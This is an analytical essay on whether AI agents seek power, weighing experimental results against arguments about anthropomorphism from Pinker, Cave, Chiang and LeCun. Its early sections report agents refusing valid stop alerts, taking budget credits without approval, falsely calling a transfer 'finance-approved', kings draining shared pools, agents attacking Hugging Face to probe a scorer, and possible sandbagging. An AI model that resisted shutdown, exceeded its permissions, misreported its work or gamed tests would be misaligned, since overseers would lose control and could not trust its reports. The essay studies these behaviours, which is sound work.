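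Most worryingly, several models sometimes refused to stop. During some tasks, the agent received a security alert with a valid code and an instruction to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude's stated reason was that the alert came as a user's message, so somebody must have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused to stop without a signed message, although the system did not use them. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. The stated reasons suggest excessive suspicion more than a wish to survive, but either would cause the same problem for someone who urgently needed to stop the agent.

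### When the honest route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed an experiment to separate the possible causes. They gave agents seven office jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service will slow down because its budget is too small. The agent can cut costs and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without approval.

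Ten models did each job three times under eight different conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Not all of these broke a rule, because some conditions allowed the shortcut. Each condition covered 210 runs, and the differences between them are more informative than the overall rate:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, with the official route open | 4 |
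| Forbidden, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Rules left vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

This pattern strongly favours the explanation that agents take shortcuts in order to complete the task. They took them far more often when they could not otherwise succeed, and almost never when the shortcut did not help. Emphasising the task's importance made no difference. Such dramatic wording would probably have had some effect if the agents had been imitating stories in which a crisis justifies breaking the rules.

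The permitted but useless shortcut also tests for a stable motive. An agent that wanted resources or control for its own sake could have taken them without breaking a rule, but agents did so in only one of 210 runs. This is not conclusive, because an agent that wanted power might not care about a few credits in an office budget. A stricter test, based on Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment with people, would let an agent accept a lower score in exchange for control over another agent.

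The records of individual runs also suggest that the agents were trying to complete their task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined all 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent had clearly taken a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first. GLM-5.1, for example, reduced the cloud service's costs as far as it safely could, found that it was still 500 credits short, and took them from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

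Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were both among the leading models of early 2026, so a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Differences in training are a more plausible cause.

The agents' reasons for taking shortcuts were also fairly easy to outweigh. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs in which the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers either reminded them of the rule or gave them an approved way to report the problem. Gallow and Thorstad argue that an agent can have a reason to seek power and a stronger reason not to, and these agents seem to have behaved this way.

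Some agents misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not think such statements prove deliberate deception, and they found no sign of a coherent plan against the users. But a false report can hide a broken rule whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

### Giving one agent power over others

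Experiments with several agents are more relevant to dominance than taking credits from a budget is, but researchers often set up the conflict in advance. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review, describes how agents compete when resources are scarce or when researchers give them conflicting goals. Some agents claimed false identities and manipulated their group to eliminate rivals. In *Hoodwinked*, a game similar to Mafia, more advanced models played better because they were more persuasive. Players have to deceive each other to win such a game, so their lies are evidence of skill rather than of a wish to rule.

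Agents can also cooperate without being told to. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a system called AgentVerse, in which agents volunteered to help one another and adjusted their behaviour to fit the group. Human writing contains plenty of helpfulness and conformity as well as rivalry, so imitation could explain both cooperation and rivalry among agents.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examined what agents do once they have power. Four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can normally take up to $30. Whatever remains then doubles, to at most $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what all four leave behind.

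In one version of the game, the agents are equals. In another, one agent is a boss, who sees what the others have taken before making its own choice. A king moves last too, but can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and may lie. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The percentages of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds were, for six of them:

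| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, giving one agent more power reduced this survival rate by 64.9% on average. Most of the kings also did badly for themselves, so the drop may not show that language models become tyrants as soon as they get the chance. Suppose that each of the three peasants takes $15 from a full pool, which leaves $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20, and the remaining $60 doubles to refill the pool. A king who takes all $75 earns 25, but the pool collapses. This king gains 5 in the first round but gives up 20 in each of the 11 remaining rounds.

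Taking everything makes sense only in the last round. In the runs where their pools lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share at the end, as we would expect if they were using their power to earn more. The GPT-4o mini kings took an average of 96% of what remained, and their pools collapsed after one round. Even a king that cared only about ruling should have avoided this, because the collapse also ended its reign.

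When Borah tested six of the models separately, all of them chose the more profitable long-term strategy in at least 92% of questions, so poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the greed. The greedy models may have failed to apply this knowledge during the game, or they may have imitated the greedy kings of history and fiction. Borah tried to limit imitation by giving the agents no names, ages or personalities.

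The difference between kings and peasants is evidence against a fixed character, because the same model played both. In a sample of reasoning from the game in which the king may lie, GPT-4o showed concern for others 88% of the time as a peasant but 50% as a king. A stable motive could still exist if peasants have no opportunity to act on it, but it would have to vary greatly between models and not simply grow with ability. GPT-5 destroyed the pool in every run as king, while Gemini 3.1 Flash and the older GPT-4o never did in the version without lying.

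Borah based the game on an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 280 people played in groups of four. Giving one person the powers of a boss or king also damaged cooperation in that experiment. But the people played only once, so a human king had no future rounds to lose. In both experiments the researchers assigned the power, so neither shows how hard the players would have worked to get it.

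### Incidents and developers' tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, and they concluded that it seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked (METR, 2026). This supports the explanation that the attack was a means to a task, although the agents apparently cared about getting a high score rather than about what the test was supposed to measure. Training that rewards high scores could produce such a preference. This would be a kind of motive, and a dangerous one, but not a wish to dominate. The Decoder reports that METR wants further investigation of the motives behind such incidents and how training produces those motives.

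OpenAI later built a test based on the incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. If this result holds outside the test, developers can remove such behaviour without making a model less capable. That would be hard to explain if intelligence itself produced the behaviour.

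Anthropic's recent assessments are also fairly reassuring. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, roughly the risk that its behaviour conflicts with what people intend, as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes no new concerning properties of this kind. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 showed less risky behaviour on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 did. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own products, and they cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides seeking power.

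All such tests are also weakened by the possibility that a model may recognise them. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, agents clearly mentioned the possibility of a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs. One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoned that breaking the rules would make it fail an alignment test. Other agents may have suspected a test without mentioning it. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of awareness limits what its results show.

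A model could also deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI has admitted it would probably not catch Astra doing this covertly. A model that hid a dominance motive in every test would produce the same results as a model without one. But this possibility is not evidence that such a motive exists, because a hidden motive is compatible with any test result. Behaviour in ordinary use may be more informative, because a model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools, but says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

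## When is it justified to read human motives into another mind?

Readers who learn that a language model, playing a king, emptied a pool it shared with its subjects will probably think of greedy human kings. This is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental traits to something that is not human, whether or not the attribution is correct. It is correct to call a dog hungry, but not to call the sea angry. People who doubt that machines will want to rule often say that their opponents are making the same kind of mistake about machines, and several have tried to explain why.

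### Alpha males, empires and start-ups

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of machines taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that despots exist because natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few people imagine artificial intelligence developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Female hyenas and bonobos often dominate males, and hens form pecking orders, so this contrast between the sexes seems too simple. But his main point, that being intelligent is different from wanting something, doesn't depend on that contrast.

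In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker objects to the argument that a machine more intelligent than humans would domesticate or exterminate us, as we have done to many other animals. He says this argument treats intelligence as a potion that creatures possess in different amounts. He compares it to worrying that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle now that they fly better than eagles. He adds that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cleverly barbecue themselves for people to eat.

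The comparison with planes is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ability brings desire with it. But a machine could harm people without wanting to, just as a farmer can lose his land to a runway even though no plane wants his cattle. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker considers stories in which a machine harms people by single-mindedly pursuing a goal they gave it. He calls these stories self-refuting, because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet too stupid to see what people had meant. This argument is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation, because a machine could understand our wishes perfectly and still have no reason to follow them, just as a swindler may understand exactly what his customers want and cheat them anyway.

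Pinker also thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would leave out safeguards. He observed in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over its lab. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports his view of motives more than his confidence in safeguards.

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, looks for the source of the fear in political history. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes how people have used intelligence to justify ruling others. Aristotle argued that nature intends some people to command and others to obey, according to how much reason they have, and he placed educated men above labourers, women and animals. This idea had less influence for most of the next two thousand years, because Christians valued piety more than cleverness and kings claimed their thrones by inheritance or divine right. Europeans returned to it from the seventeenth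 century, when they needed to justify conquering other peoples.

Alfred Binet designed his 1905 intelligence test to find children who needed special teaching, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement used scores from such tests to rank people. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of these psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to claim that some races were innately more intelligent than others, but later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

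Cave argues that, given this history, people in the West understandably fear that more intelligent machines will enslave them. The researcher Kate Crawford has observed that affluent white men warn most loudly about superintelligence. Cave suggests this is because they have gained most from the belief that intelligence entitles people to rule, so they have most to lose if something more intelligent comes along.

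This may explain part of the fear, but it can't explain why people disagree about it, since Pinker and LeCun belong to the same group and are not worried. Also, the tradition Cave describes is about who deserves to rule, not who wants to. Plato, whom Cave places at its beginning, wanted philosophers to be kings. But he expected them to find governing a burden, and he thought the best-governed city was the one whose rulers were least eager to rule.

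The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang traces the fear of a domineering AI to a more recent source, the behaviour of technology companies. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI system that destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields so that it can pick more. Chiang argues that technology companies pursue their goals just as obsessively, grow exponentially and destroy every competitor. He thinks the technologists who warn about AI are probably sincere, but that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

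Musk's strawberry picker, unlike Pinker's alpha male, has no wish to rule anybody. Chiang's comparison with companies may even be a reason to worry about it. A company has no hormones, and most of its employees may be kind, yet Chiang believes it can do great harm in pursuit of market share because nothing rewards it for stopping to reconsider. If he is right about companies, something people built can already behave rather like the strawberry picker.

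### What the origin of a fear can prove

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that anyone can invent a story like Chiang's about any belief. For example, one could claim that superstar physicists such as Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because they themselves draw university money away from the arts. Nobody would accept this as evidence against black holes. Alexander also warned that amateur therapists like to interpret a patient's fears as projection. When a patient says that her husband hates their children, they may decide that she secretly hates the children herself, and then be shocked to learn that he is abusing them.

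Alexander also disputes Chiang's history, arguing that the worry about superintelligence came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later. Pinker, Cave and Chiang also disagree about what is being projected, which doesn't help the charge of projection. All three could be partly right, but Alexander's complaint was that such explanations are easy to find.

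Explaining where the fear of domineering machines came from can remove a reason for sharing it, though it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that advanced machines would try to rule people, and you learn that a well-informed friend fears they would. If she would have this fear 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 69%. If she is projecting, and would have the fear 90% of the time either way, your estimate should stay at 20%.

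So even if the friend's fear is shown to be pure projection, that only makes it worthless as evidence. It doesn't bring the estimate below 20% or show that machines are safe. It also has no effect on arguments that people can check for themselves. Whatever psychological reasons Russell had for thinking of his coffee robot, the robot still does better by pressing the button. Suggesting that LeCun doubted the danger because he worked for Facebook would prove just as little.

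### Three rules for judging animal minds

People who study animals have argued about projection for much longer, and they have developed rules for avoiding mistakes. The oldest comes from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. His fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head between the railings in various places until one day he happened to lift the latch. Tony then needed about three weeks to do it reliably. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have concluded that he understood latches.

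Morgan's canon, as psychologists call the rule, is useful for interpreting dogs that seem to want to be in charge. Suppose a dog growls whenever its owner approaches the sofa. Some owners would say it wants to lead the pack, but a simpler explanation is that it likes the sofa and has found that growling keeps people away. An equally soft bed of its own should end the dispute if the dog only wants a soft place to lie, but not if it wants rank.

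Morgan's canon is less helpful for deciding which faculties are lower. Understanding a hierarchy is presumably a higher faculty than remembering where the food is, but wanting to win could be as basic as hunger. An animal doesn't need a concept of rank to enjoy making others retreat. The canon is therefore a better objection to the claim that an animal understands its rank than to the claim that it wants to dominate. In a later edition, Morgan added that a higher explanation is acceptable if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

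Frans de Waal, who studied the chimpanzees at Arnhem, worried about the opposite mistake, refusing to see human-like traits in animals or animal-like traits in ourselves. In the 1990s he named this "anthropodenial". He argued that if two closely related species behave the same way in similar circumstances, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably the same too. Otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways.

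De Waal's rule applies well to the old male Yeroen. De Waal reported that while Yeroen was losing his top position, he threw tantrums like a young ape whose mother has pushed it away. Afterwards he would sit staring into the distance, and he lost his appetite. If a deposed prime minister behaved like this, most people would say that he minded losing power. If Yeroen had valued rank only as a way to get food, it would also be odd for him to react to losing it by not eating. But months of conflict can put any animal off its food, so Yeroen's behaviour suggests a dominance motive but doesn't prove it.

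In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner described a third mistake, "anthropofabulation", which is measuring animals against an inflated picture of what humans do. A high-ranking baboon may walk up to another, wait for it to leave and sit down in its place, even though there is plenty of room elsewhere. A sceptic might deny that the baboon wants rank, on the grounds that it has no idea of a hierarchy and no plan to climb one. But a man who takes over the shared armrest on a plane probably isn't thinking about hierarchies either, and his neighbour may still call him domineering.

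Buckner's warning means we have to judge the baboon and the passenger by the same standard. Doing so doesn't establish that the baboon has a dominance motive, because we may decide that the passenger didn't have one either and that both only wanted to be comfortable.

### Four grounds for inferring a motive

Morgan's rule guards against finding motives that aren't there, and de Waal's against missing motives that are. How much weight each deserves depends on what reason we have to expect another mind to resemble ours. There are at least four possible reasons:

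- Common ancestry: relatives inherit similar brains and bodies, and often similar motives.
- Similar selection pressures: unrelated animals that face the same problem often evolve similar solutions. Humans and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, for example.
- Similar goals and circumstances: a thirsty person and a thirsty camel will both walk to the well.
- Learning from human examples: a mind that learns from people may copy them, as a parrot copies words.

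These grounds justify different conclusions. Common ancestry is the best evidence of a shared motive, because relatives inherit the mechanisms that produce their behaviour. Similar selection pressures make similar behaviour likely, but the mechanisms behind it may differ. The octopus's eye, for example, works much like a human eye, but its nerve fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells instead of in front of them. Similar circumstances justify attributing only an instrumental goal. If a mind has learned from people, we should expect it to show the outward signs of human motives, whether or not it has them.

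The four grounds apply very unevenly to different minds:

| | Common ancestry | Selection pressures | Goals and circumstances | Learning from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Recent | Very similar | Partly similar | Little in the wild |
| Raven | Very remote | Partly similar | Partly similar | Little in the wild |
| Extraterrestrial | None | Unknown | Some overlap likely | None |
| Language model | None | Mostly different | Depends on the task | Enormous |

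The case for reading human motives into another mind is strongest for the chimpanzee. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and males of both species have long competed for rank within groups whose members know each other well. Bonobos are just as closely related to us, and they also compete for rank, though with less killing. Since all three species compete this way, their common ancestor probably did too. It is therefore reasonable to assume, unless there is evidence against it, that an ambitious chimpanzee wants something like what an ambitious person wants.

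Ravens and humans last shared a common ancestor about 320 million years ago. Ravens keep track of who outranks whom, and like people they compete repeatedly with individuals they know, so it isn't surprising that their hierarchies resemble ours in some ways. But a raven's brain lacks the layered cortex of a mammal, which includes the region that made mice persist in the tube. Birds and mammals do have similar versions of some older brain parts that are important for hunger, aggression and reward. A raven might therefore enjoy winning much as we do, or it might compete for rank because of a motive with no close human equivalent, and it is hard to tell which from behaviour alone.

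We could infer an extraterrestrial's motives only from selection pressures and circumstances. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* uses selection pressures to argue about intelligent life in general, claiming that even very different systems of inheritance would not produce creatures that cooperate as much as humans do. One of its examples is the naked mole-rat, whose colonies have an average relatedness of 0.81 but contain at most about three hundred animals. This kind of argument is appropriate for minds that nobody has met because it depends on conditions that might exist anywhere. But mole-rats are mammals, and mammals may be a poor guide to what evolves on other planets.

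It is safer to predict what extraterrestrials would do from their circumstances than from human motives. Visitors from another star would need energy, so we could expect them to protect their fuel supply, but that need gives us no reason to think they would enjoy ruling us.

A language model shares no biological ancestors with us. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) includes a piece on whether machines might experience the same evolutionary forces that shaped the human self, such as the need to get along with others and to attain status. Heylighen argued that developers' choices so far seem more likely to produce flattery than defiance. Circumstances explain more of the troubling behaviour, since office agents took forbidden shortcuts mainly when they had no permitted way to finish the job.

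Of the reasons for reading human motives into another mind, learning from human examples most easily misleads people about language models. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) observes that chatbots can use language apparently as well as we do, which leaves open whether they are intelligent in the way we are. What a person says is often good evidence of what they want, but a model that has read about ambition can imitate it whether or not it wants anything. In 2023 the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a similar problem with feelings. A language model may describe pain because it has read about it, which can't be the reason a crab tends a wound.

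A motive learned from people could still be real. Plutarch says that Julius Caesar wept while reading about Alexander the Great, who had conquered so many nations at an age when Caesar had done nothing remarkable. Alexander had taken Achilles as his own model. We still regard Caesar's ambition as real because he pursued power for decades, in many different situations and at great risk to himself. If a language model did the same when its task gave it no reason to, we should take the motive seriously, even if the model had learned it from human writing.

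### The brilliant member of staff

LeCun compares intelligent machines to human staff. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote that people will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". Shibu (2025), in *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*, reports that LeCun told a conference that everyone would have a staff of "superintelligent, beautiful people", and that he enjoys working with people smarter than he is. He was still using the comparison in May 2026, when he said that everyone is going to be a boss, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

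The picture of AI as a willing staff member comes from human life, just as the picture of AI as an alpha male does. A staff member is a primate with the same evolutionary history as her boss. She may have no wish to lead, but she also has a salary, a home to go to, a reputation to protect and an employer who can dismiss her. None of this automatically applies to a machine. Good human assistants therefore don't show that machines will be content to serve, any more than despots show that machines will want to rule.

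Human staff have also taken over from their employers. In the seventh and early eighth centuries, officials called mayors of the palace gradually came to govern the Frankish kingdom on behalf of its kings, who kept the highest rank but lost most of their power. In 751 one of these officials, Pepin the Short, deposed the king and took the crown. Power can shift this way even if the staff have no ambition. A minister who depends on cleverer officials for every fact and draft may end up approving whatever they suggest. LeCun expects humans to stay on top because we will set the agenda, but a boss who can't judge the work may set it only in name.

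LeCun could reply that he is describing a design goal and inferring nothing from human staff. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he expects machines to become as intelligent as humans in all domains and explains how he would like them to plan. Someone specifies a desired state, and the system uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions and search for a series that would bring that state about. Nobody would have to guess such a machine's goal, because a person would have chosen it. But a person also chose the goal of Russell's coffee robot, so LeCun would still have to explain how designers can specify everything else that a good assistant takes for granted.

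Another possible reply is that AI lacks the causes of palace coups. The Decoder reports LeCun's view that AI is not designed to fight for the same resources as humans, and that survival and reproduction are not its primary goals. Pepin and his king, by contrast, wanted the same throne. The difference is relevant, but data centres already use electricity, land and money that people could use for other things. A machine could also pursue survival as a means to another goal.

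LeCun could also make the more modest claim that intelligence doesn't have to come with a wish to lead, since some clever people don't want to lead. Used this way, the comparison is sound and a good argument against the universal thesis. It shows that such a mind is possible, but not that engineers will build one.

Finally, LeCun could say that a mind doesn't have a particular motive unless something has put it there. The wish to dominate is a particular motive, so people who expect it in a machine should explain where it would come from. This is a strong reply, and Morgan would probably have approved of it. But the wish to carry out an employer's intentions faithfully is a particular motive too. The argument therefore lets LeCun assume that his ideal staff member lacks ambition, but not that it is loyal. To show that machines will also be loyal, he would need evidence of how well engineers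 can instil loyalty and test for it.
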